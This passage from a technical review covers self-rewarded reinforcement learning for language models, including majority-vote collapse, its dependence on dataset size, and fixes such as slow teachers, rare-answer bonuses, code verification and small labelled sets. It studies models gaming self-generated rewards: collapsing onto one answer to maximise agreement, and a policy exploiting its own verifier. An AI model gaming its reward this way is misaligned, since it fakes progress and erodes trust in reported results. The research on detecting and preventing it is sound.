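He et al. found that the number of training problems strongly affects whether training collapses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. Every run used 32 problems per step for 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose as accuracy fell. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

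The model saw each problem 600 times in the 32-problem runs and about 38 times in the 512-problem runs, so repetition cannot have caused the collapse here. Even training on 32 problems with wrong majority answers did no obvious damage. After 100 steps, all the labels in that run were wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved.

Shafayat et al. suggest that training on a small set stops by itself. Once all the rollouts for a problem agree, every advantage is zero and the problem no longer changes the model. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts disagree, so training keeps pushing the model toward agreement. He et al. add that a small set changes the model less. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

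However, some models collapse even when trained on a small set of problems. In Wang and colleagues' runs on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, two models that started below 1% accuracy collapsed. The thresholds of 128 and 512 come from one model and one source of problems.

### Why many problems fail together

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that dataset size matters because some changes to a model's weights shift its answers to all problems in the same direction, for example by making it more likely to answer 1. Training on every problem contributes to such a shift, while the model's preference for a particular answer to one problem is reinforced only by that problem's share of the training.

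Ding's model has $N$ problems with two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds, or logit, of answering + on problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + L v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is shared by all of them, and $L$ sets how strongly the shared part affects each problem. If $p$ is the probability of + and each vote uses three samples, the average push on a problem's logit is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

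The push is zero at $p = 0.5$ and otherwise moves the model toward the more likely answer. It grows with confidence until $p$ reaches about 0.79 (a logit of about 1.32), then weakens.

Suppose half the problems have a logit of +0.5 and the other half −0.5. The pushes cancel, so the shared part does not move. If sampling noise then raises every logit by 0.1, problems at +0.6 get a push of +0.067 and those at −0.4 get a push of −0.047. The average push is about +0.010, so the shift grows. If the problems had started at +2 and −2, the same shift would produce an average push of about −0.004 and shrink. A common bias therefore grows when the model is undecided on the problems and shrinks when it is confident.

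Meanwhile, each problem is also becoming more confident in its own answer, which eventually ends the amplification. In a set of $N$ problems, each gets $1/N$ of the training, so this takes longer in a larger set. The common bias grows at a rate that does not depend on $N$, so a larger set gives it more time to grow. Ding estimates that it takes over when the number of problems exceeds

$$N = \frac{\ln(1/d)}{L^2 G}, \qquad G = \ln\frac{F_{\max}}{F(a)}$$

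Here $d$ is the size of the initial bias from sampling noise, $a$ is the size of the problems' initial logits, and $F_{\max}$ is the largest value of $F$, about 0.096. As the initial confidence grows, $G$ shrinks, reaching zero at a logit of 1.32.

If $d = 0.01$, $L = 0.1$ and the initial logit is 0.5 (so the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time), then $F(0.5)$ is 0.058 and $G$ is ln(0.096 / 0.058), or about 0.51. The critical number is 4.61 / (0.01 × 0.51), or about 900 problems. It rises to about 8,000 if the initial logit is 1, which gives the preferred answer a probability of 73%. With an initial logit of 0.5, doubling $L$ to 0.2 lowers the critical number from 900 to about 225.

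Ding checked the formula in simulations that included random sampling and voting. With $L = 0.1$ and an initial logit of 0.5, the transition came at about 536 problems. This differs from the formula's prediction partly because the bias can flip the minority before it reaches 1. Solving the equations exactly with $d = 0.01$ gives a threshold of about 700, and the noise in the simulations acted like a somewhat larger $d$. In the runs that collapsed, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer.

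The other test used a small Transformer that decided whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Collapse became more common with more training problems and with less confident starting models. Ding then changed the network's output so that a uniform shift towards one answer cancelled out. That version never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added a shared bias back. Removing and restoring the shared direction in this way gives good evidence that it can cause collapse.

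Predicting collapse from the starting network worked less well. Simulations based on its initial state matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. For one network, the theory put almost no problems in the undecided range, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The predictions treat the links between problems as fixed. These links changed a lot during training in some of the other networks, but they changed little in this one, so changing links do not explain its collapses.

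Ding also tried rewarding an even balance of answers across problems. This stopped the network from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned a balanced rule unrelated to the task. Checking only for one repeated answer would miss this failure. Ding did not test a pretrained language model or estimate $L$ for one, so the formula cannot yet explain why the runs by He and colleagues failed at 512 problems.

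### Correct answers lost early in training

A model can lose correct answers well before its overall accuracy falls. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through majority-vote training on small benchmarks. On average in their main analysis, 44.5% of problems were reliably solved from the start, 21.6% got worse and 0.7% were newly learned. They describe the 21.6% both as problems that went from correct to incorrect and as problems whose accuracy dropped, which would include much milder losses.

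The losses were largest for the weakest model. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, 53.8% of problems got worse and 0.2% were learned. On problems that got worse or stayed wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of votes at the start of training but almost none in the final third. Once a wrong answer led the vote, the correct one rarely regained the lead.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' report that accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% for the same model and benchmark. If the correct answer almost never won the vote on 54% of problems, and the votes had become nearly unanimous, single-answer accuracy could not be much above 46%. The 52.1% may come from an earlier checkpoint, or the model may still have given many correct answers in a minority of its samples. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but its direction matches the sharpening calculation, in which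 a correct answer with a share of 0.30 almost disappears within four steps.

The majority answers changed most often early in training, then settled, and accuracy fell only after that. A stable vote can therefore mean that the model has settled on wrong answers.

### Which answer wins

The sharpening theorem assumes the initial favourite always wins. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how often it does. The researchers trained three language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on ten-option multiple-choice questions, using majority-vote rewards and single-letter answers. They counted a question as locked in when one letter reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 locked questions later switched to another letter.

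When two answers start close, the first few votes largely determine the winner. Each vote uses a small sample, so the runner-up can take the lead by chance, and the reward then widens whatever lead exists. In the simplest version of their theory, the runner-up wins if normally distributed noise exceeds the initial gap between the two logits. This happens about 16% of the time if the gap is one standard deviation of the noise, and about 31% if it is half a standard deviation. Smaller training steps average over more votes, which favours the initial leader.

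In a real network, updating one answer also changes the logits of the others. Hwang and colleagues measured these effects before training and used them to simulate each run. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in settings they had not used before, the predicted probabilities had an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.149, compared with about 0.224 for a statistical model fitted to the outcomes themselves. Outcomes that look arbitrary are therefore partly predictable from the starting model.

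Questions also affected one another. When the researchers trained on 64 questions together, the initial leader won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when they trained on each question alone. Training together also made some letters more common across the whole set, and these shifts closely matched the predictions. This is the best evidence from pretrained language models for the shared influence that Ding describes, although the paper does not report whole sets collapsing to one letter.

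An upset can help. For 113 of the 500 questions given to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right. But the reward does not distinguish these questions from those where an upset replaces a correct answer. The results may differ for long chains of thought, where the model can reach the same answer in many ways.

### How errors can cancel and still build up

Wilson and colleagues found that errors from wrong majority labels nearly cancel within a single update. This can be consistent with Ding's account of a bias shared by many problems, because in Ding's model the pushes from different problems also cancel at the start, except for a small leftover bias. Collapse begins when that bias makes the next updates slightly less balanced. For example, a bias of 0.01 that grows by 5% per update would reach 1 after about 95 updates, but only about 0.036 after the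 26 steps that Wilson and colleagues ran.

In both accounts, larger batches also offer limited protection. In Ding's simulations, raising the batch size from 8 to 128 problems increased the critical number only from 355 to 765, because a larger batch reduces the initial bias but not its rate of growth. Wilson and colleagues found that doubling the batch did not close the gap with gold rewards.

Self-rewarded training could therefore improve accuracy at first because errors cancel out, then collapse as a shared bias grows. If so, errors from different problems should start to point in the same direction before accuracy falls. Neither study measured this in a language model approaching collapse, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

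### From small models to large ones

Larger models also collapsed in these experiments. The largest was Qwen3-14B-Base, which Shafayat and colleagues trained on the DAPO problems. Its accuracy collapsed as the 7-billion-parameter model's had. In the experiments by He and colleagues, larger models collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed before the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter version.

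Being able to solve the problems before training seems to help more. In Lin and colleagues' runs on MATH-500, Qwen3-4B reliably solved 74.4% of the problems from the start and got worse on only 0.8%. A much stronger model would probably be safe on the same problems for the same reason. But self-reward is most useful on problems too hard for anyone to supply answers, and a stronger model's answers to those may be just as inconsistent as these small models' answers were on competition mathematics.

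Thresholds such as 512 problems or 1,000 steps are unlikely to apply to other training runs, since they depend on the model's confidence, the problems and the training settings. But the incentive to collapse exists at any model size, because a model can always earn the full majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every problem. None of these studies trained a large enough model for long enough to show whether a frontier model would end up giving one answer to everything.

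## Keeping self-reward useful: preparation, early stopping and added checks

Long training runs that use majority votes or confidence scores as the reward tend to collapse, but the early gains can still be useful. Getting and keeping those gains depends largely on the starting model, the number of training problems, when training stops, and whether the team can add even a weak outside check.

### Preparing the model

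In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models under three kinds of poor supervision: only eight training problems, wrong labels, and rewards from the model itself. They made labels wrong by replacing the reference answer with the model's most common wrong answer, much like the label a mistaken majority vote would produce.

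Most models did about as well with 30% of the labels wrong as with all of them correct. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% were wrong, while Llama got worse once 50% were wrong. Self-generated rewards did more damage than wrong labels. Majority voting helped only the mathematics-specialized Qwen models, and self-certainty ended in collapse in every setting. One possible reason is that wrong labels stay fixed during training, whereas the majority answer changes as the model's errors spread.

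In the runs with eight mathematics problems, they recorded the step at which the training reward first reached 99% of its maximum.

| Model | Reward levels off | Gain on MATH-500 by then (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Step 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Step 170 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Step 55 | 10.8 |

Llama learned to answer the eight problems fastest but improved least on new ones. Leaked test problems and formatting probably inflate Qwen's gains, but Llama's early plateau doesn't depend on either.

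Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to faithfulness, meaning whether a response's reasoning supports its final answer, as judged by a language model. On mathematics, Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, but far fewer of its correct answers followed from the reasoning. Faithfulness alone did not separate the models in the other two domains, since nearly all correct responses to science questions were faithful, and Llama and Qwen2.5-Math scored about the same on graph puzzles. The variety among faithful responses matched the results in all three domains, but this combined measure needs testing on more models.

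They then changed the starting model. They took the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, pretrained one copy further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, and fine-tuned both copies on 43,500 problems with either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning using eight problems, 70% wrong labels, or majority votes as labels.

Fine-tuning on traces produced modest gains with eight problems and with majority votes, but none with wrong labels. Adding the further pretraining produced the largest gains in all three settings. Fine-tuning on solutions alone mostly failed, even after that pretraining, and the official instruction-tuned model did not improve in any setting. Gandhi and colleagues had shown that priming a Llama model with reasoning behaviours helps it learn from a verifier. These runs extend that result to weaker rewards, though they cover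 only one small model and only mathematics.

However, the preparation that made the later label-free training work did use labels. Rahman and colleagues checked traces against reference answers and kept only those that ended in the correct answer.

### Choosing a small target set

Majority-vote training is safest on a small set of questions that the model must answer anyway. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 40 AMC problems, with all 40 in every batch. Both the majority-vote reward and the gold reward rose and then levelled off, and accuracy improved on AMC and on AIME 2024, which was not in the training set. When trained on about 17,000 DAPO problems, the same model improved and then declined, consistent with the effect of dataset size described earlier.

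Training on a small set of problems does not prevent collapse if the model can solve almost none of them, as the results on AIME 2025 showed. It therefore helps to know in advance how much a model can train on self-reward before it collapses.

### Measuring how long a model lasts

He and colleagues propose testing a model directly by training it on majority votes with deliberately harsh settings. They record the Model Collapse Step, the step at which fewer than 1% of the vote rewards match the gold rewards. A model that takes longer to reach this step should also gain more from ordinary RLVR.

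They tried this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Three collapsed within 22 steps, and the other four lasted between 112 and 195. The collapse step tracked each model's gain on AIME 2024 from training with reference answers at least as well as the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did. But the seven models fall into two clusters, so the test may do little more than separate weak starting models from strong ones.

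The seven tests took an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion for training all seven models with reference answers. The saving is smaller for good candidates because they take longer to collapse. At 32 problems per step, a model that lasts 195 steps uses 6,240 problems, over a third of the 17,000 in one full pass, while a model that fails at step 14 uses only 448.

A team needs reference answers for at least a sample of the problems to find the step as He and colleagues define it, because doing so requires comparing vote rewards with gold rewards. He and colleagues describe the test as needing no reference answers, but this is true only of the training.

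### Warning signs without labels

Several signs of trouble are visible from the model's outputs alone:

- Unrelated problems start to get the same final answer.
- The majority-vote reward jumps while the KL divergence from the starting model rises sharply.
- Responses shrink to a few tokens, fill up with repeated text or run to the length limit.
- The training reward has levelled off, so further training has little left to teach.
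- The flip rate drops. This is the share of problems whose majority answer changed since the previous step.

In the runs by Lin and colleagues, the flip rate fell before accuracy did. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the flip rate fell. But the flip rate also falls when a model settles on correct answers, so a drop is a reason to check the run but doesn't prove that it has failed.

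Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate to adjust training. It shrinks the reward while a problem's majority answer is unstable, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips some updates once one answer dominates a problem that used to be contested. Across four benchmarks, it raised average accuracy from 24.1% with plain majority voting to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The smaller gain for Qwen3-4B makes sense, since plain majority voting had worsened its results on far fewer MATH-500 problems.

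None of these signs distinguishes a correct consensus from a wrong one, but a small labelled set does. With 200 problems, the standard error is about 3 points at 70% accuracy. The simplest stopping rule is to score each checkpoint on such a set, keep the best one, and end the run when the score has clearly fallen. Checks should start early, since Intuitor made nearly all its mathematics gains in ten updates.

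### Taking the vote from elsewhere

In plain majority voting, the same responses set the label and earn the reward. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the label less dependent on the responses being rewarded in two ways.

In one version of self-reward, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases every question. The majority answer to each phrasing then serves as the label for the other. This reduces the reward for errors caused by the wording of one phrasing, but if the model being trained misunderstands both phrasings in the same way, its wrong answer still wins both votes and is rewarded.

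The other version takes the vote from a teacher, a copy of the model that follows the policy slowly:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{policy}}$$

During training, $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. If the policy did not change, the teacher would close 63% of the gap between them in 100 steps at $\alpha = 0.99$, but only 1% at $\alpha = 0.9999$.

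The table shows accuracy in percent after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of the label | Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base, AMC | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2 | 21.1 | 39.2 | 10.5 |
| Reference answers | 83.6 | 52.9 | 49.4 | 25.9 |
| Majority vote | 73.4 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 17.6 |
| Vote on rephrased question | 73.8 | 43.8 | 46.0 | 20.9 |
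| Slow teacher's vote | 77.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 | 19.7 |
| Both | 79.2 | 49.0 | 48.6 | 21.8 |

Rephrasing kept training stable on MATH but not on the DAPO problems, while the slow teacher kept it stable on both. The teacher has to keep learning, though. When Zhang and colleagues froze it, Llama's score on MATH-500 fell from 49.8% to 45.0%.

A slow teacher is still an average of past policies, so an error that persists in the policy will eventually reach the teacher. The published curves cover roughly 300 steps, while the most stable majority-vote runs by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps. The teacher may therefore only delay collapse.

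*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) introduces OM-GRPO, which still rewards agreement but leaves the tokens of the final answer out of the update. Changing those tokens is the quickest way for a model to agree with itself, and it accounts for most of the collapse. Training on the reasoning alone stayed stable for ten passes through the data.

### Rewarding novelty

Another approach keeps the vote but discourages the model from writing the same thing every time. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes EVOL-RL, which gives majority answers a reward between 0.5 and 1 and minority answers a reward between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, reasoning that differs more from the other responses earns a higher reward.

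Suppose four of eight rollouts give the majority answer, and in each half three responses are near-copies of each other and one is distinctive. In the majority half, the distinctive response gets a reward of 1 and the near-copies get 0.5 each. In the minority half, the rewards are −0.5 and −1. After GRPO's normalization, the advantages are +1.44 for the distinctive majority response, +0.80 for the majority near-copies, −0.48 for the distinctive minority response and −1.12 for the minority near-copies. A correct minority answer therefore still becomes less likely, though more slowly.

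Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024 without labels and tested it on AIME 2025. The base model had a pass@1 of 5.5% and a pass@16 of 30.0%. TTRL lowered these to 4.6% and 18.5%, and EVOL-RL raised them to 17.1% and 42.0%.

That gain came mainly from the other parts of EVOL-RL, which include an entropy bonus and a higher upper clipping limit. The model still reached 15.9% and 37.4% without the novelty reward, but only 6.6% and 27.8% without the entropy bonus. The novelty reward mattered more when the model was trained on MATH-500, adding 5 points to pass@1 and 7 to pass@16 on AIME 2025.

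Refining how votes are counted has brought smaller gains. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) gives more weight to groups of responses with similar reasoning and high confidence. Across 42 pairs of models and benchmarks, it gained 21.7 points over the untrained models, compared with 20.4 for TTRL. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights votes by confidence and gives different subgroups of responses separate labels, which raised Qwen3-8B's average over four benchmarks from 58.2% to 62.2%. In the same comparison, EVOL-RL only matched plain TTRL and Co-rewarding's rephrasing version reached 52.5%, so a method that keeps long runs stable may not be the best choice for a short one.

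### How large a rare-answer bonus must be

Trainers usually choose the size of such bonuses by trial and error. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how large the bonus must be, in a simple case, to stop one answer from taking over. If $n$ of the $G$ rollouts for a problem share an answer, each gets an extra reward of $-c\log(n/G)$, which is larger for rarer answers and scales with $c$.

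Take $G = 16$ and a model close to collapse, with 15 rollouts giving one answer and one giving another. The 15 each earn $1 + 0.065c$, and the odd one earns $2.773c$. The odd one earns more once $2.708c$ exceeds 1, and 2.708 is the logarithm of 15. The threshold is therefore

$$c = \frac{1}{\log(G-1)} = \frac{1}{2.708} \approx 0.369$$

If the trainer adds the bonus before GRPO's normalization, the normalization doesn't change which answer comes out ahead, because it divides all the rewards in a group by the same number. If the trainer adds the bonus afterward, it has to overcome a larger gap. The standard deviation of 15 ones and a zero is 0.242, so dividing by it widens the gap between the two rewards from 1 to 4.13, and the threshold for this group rises to 4.13 / 2.708, or about 1.53.

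Preventing collapse takes less than rescuing a model that has nearly collapsed. For a policy that still spreads its probability over many answers, Hwang and Hwang calculate a threshold after normalization of 0.938 for free-form answers and 1.074 for questions with ten options. These are about 2.5 to 3 times the 0.369 needed before normalization. Across group sizes from 8 to 64, the ratio is between 2.3 and 3.2.

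They tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with eight rollouts for each of 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the majority answer was wrong on half of them. In this setup, the threshold before normalization is 0.514. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. A coefficient of 0.6 applied before normalization cut this to 2% or less in all six seeds, while the same coefficient applied after normalization left it at 62% to 77%.

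The bonus raised pass@32 from 56.1% to 71.0% but lowered pass@1 from 48.1% to 36.5%, barely above the 35.4% before training. Training without the bonus is therefore better for users who draw only one answer. When a learned reward model was used to select one of 32 answers, the selected answer was correct on 56.9% of problems with the bonus and 52.6% without it. Both results were below the untrained model's 60.3%, so neither kind of training helped when answers were selected this way.

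The calculation treats each problem separately, but in real training all problems share the model's weights, so the thresholds are starting points for a search. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, in this simplified setting, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking. Such a bonus can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but moving that answer into first place requires information from outside the vote.

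### Letting code execution weight the vote

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes T³RL, a method that checks a model's answers by running code. A language model turns the calculations in each rollout into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets five votes instead of one.

In the earlier group of eight rollouts, four answered 12, two answered 15, which is correct, and two answered 7. Each rollout that passes the check counts as five votes, and each of the others counts as one. If only the two correct rollouts pass, 15 wins by ten votes to four. If the check also passes one of the 12s by mistake, 15 still wins by ten votes to eight. If it passes two of them, 12 wins by twelve votes to ten.

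The check was right about only 73.2% of rollouts for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is a good reason to keep some weight on unverified rollouts. Discarding them entirely worked less reliably. The program repeats the rollout's own approach, so it can catch an arithmetic error but may accept a solution that calculates correctly from a misreading of the question.

T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons of models and benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 15.8% with TTRL to 20.8% with T³RL on AIME 2024, and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Verification changed the winning answer on 5.4% of AIME questions and 12.9% of MATH-500 questions, so the larger AIME gain may be partly due to chance. Verification adds work but can still reduce total token use. With 16 verified rollouts per question, the model reached 20.0% on AIME with 60% fewer tokens than TTRL used with 64 rollouts.

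A more exact tool, a solver called Z3, helped much more on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. The language model translated each solution into constraints for Z3 to check. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5% with this method but fell from 52.1% to 48.6% with plain TTRL.

### Adding a few labels

In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled problems and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Training on 1,000 labelled problems alone gave about 39.4%, slightly more than the 38.3% that the best label-free method reached with 45,000 problems. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems with an entropy reward raised the labelled run's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

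TraPO instead selects which unlabelled problems to use. It tracks the model's accuracy on labelled problems across training passes, and keeps the unlabelled problems whose majority share changes in a similar way. With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, the score rose to 42.6%. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, it exceeded the score from training on all 45,000 labels, which suggests that the number of labels did not limit the fully labelled run.

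The selection rule can still accept a wrong majority. For example, if accuracy on labelled problems rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 while a wrong answer's share of the votes rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, the similarity score between the two sequences is 0.997 out of 1. The labelled problems may help as much by steadily moving the shared weights in the right direction as by identifying reliable votes.

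It also matters which problems a team labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares rules for choosing 20% of the DAPO problems to label, including one based on how much the sampled answers disagree. Labeling only problems with disagreement would miss those where the model confidently gives the same wrong answer, so a team should also label some problems at random. The random labels also give an unbiased estimate of how often the majority answer is wrong.

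### When checking is easier than solving

In Countdown, four numbers can form 7,680 expressions, counting every order, choice of operations and placement of brackets, though many are equivalent. Finding one that reaches the target may take a long search, but checking a proposed expression only takes three calculations and making sure that it uses each number once. Checking is easier than solving in other tasks too. Running a program is easier than writing it, and a proof checker can verify in seconds a proof that took months to find. But often the only way to check a bare answer to a competition problem is to solve the problem again.

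He and colleagues tested whether a model can exploit this gap by itself. They had Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters solve Countdown puzzles, then gave each model a second prompt asking whether its solution was correct, and used the verdict as the reward. Both models ended up performing much better than versions trained with length-normalized log-probability as the reward.

The verdicts' agreement with the gold reward dipped at around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy trying to exploit its own judgement. Agreement then recovered to somewhat above 50%, and true accuracy rose throughout. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

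By the definition used here, self-verification is an intrinsic reward, because the model gives the verdict and training changes the weights that produce it. He and colleagues class it as external, and the task does supply something external, since whether an expression equals 31 does not depend on the model. This makes self-verification better founded than agreement or confidence. It becomes an outside check when something that training cannot alter, such as an interpreter, gives the verdict. T³RL falls in between when the policy writes its own checking code, because training can change the code but not the interpreter that runs it. In that version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 16.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% under TTRL and 20.8% when a separate model wrote the code. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, it made almost no difference which model wrote the code.

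A few lines of code can check Countdown solutions perfectly, so self-verification is useful only on tasks where checking is easy but hard to program. A team that tries it should regularly test the checker on solutions known to be wrong. If the checker starts to accept more of them, the policy is learning to get wrong solutions past it.

### Choosing by situation

The recommendations for open-ended answers rest on the least evidence, since nearly all these experiments used mathematics or puzzles with short answers.

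| Situation | What to train on | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable verifier | The verifier's reward. Self-reward is at most a short warm-up. | Audit the verifier's errors and track a second, trusted score. |
| A few labels | Labelled problems first, then selected unlabelled ones if they beat the labels alone. | Hold back 100 to 200 random labels to choose the checkpoint. |
| No labels, short answers | Majority votes on a small target set, with code execution in the vote where possible. For larger sets, a slow teacher's votes. | Start from a model that already solves a fair share of the problems. Stop early, and watch for repeated answers across problems. |
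| No labels, open-ended answers | Any part a program can check, such as tests or format constraints. Otherwise, consider leaving the weights alone. | Keep any confidence-reward run very short, and have people compare outputs from before and after without knowing which is which. |
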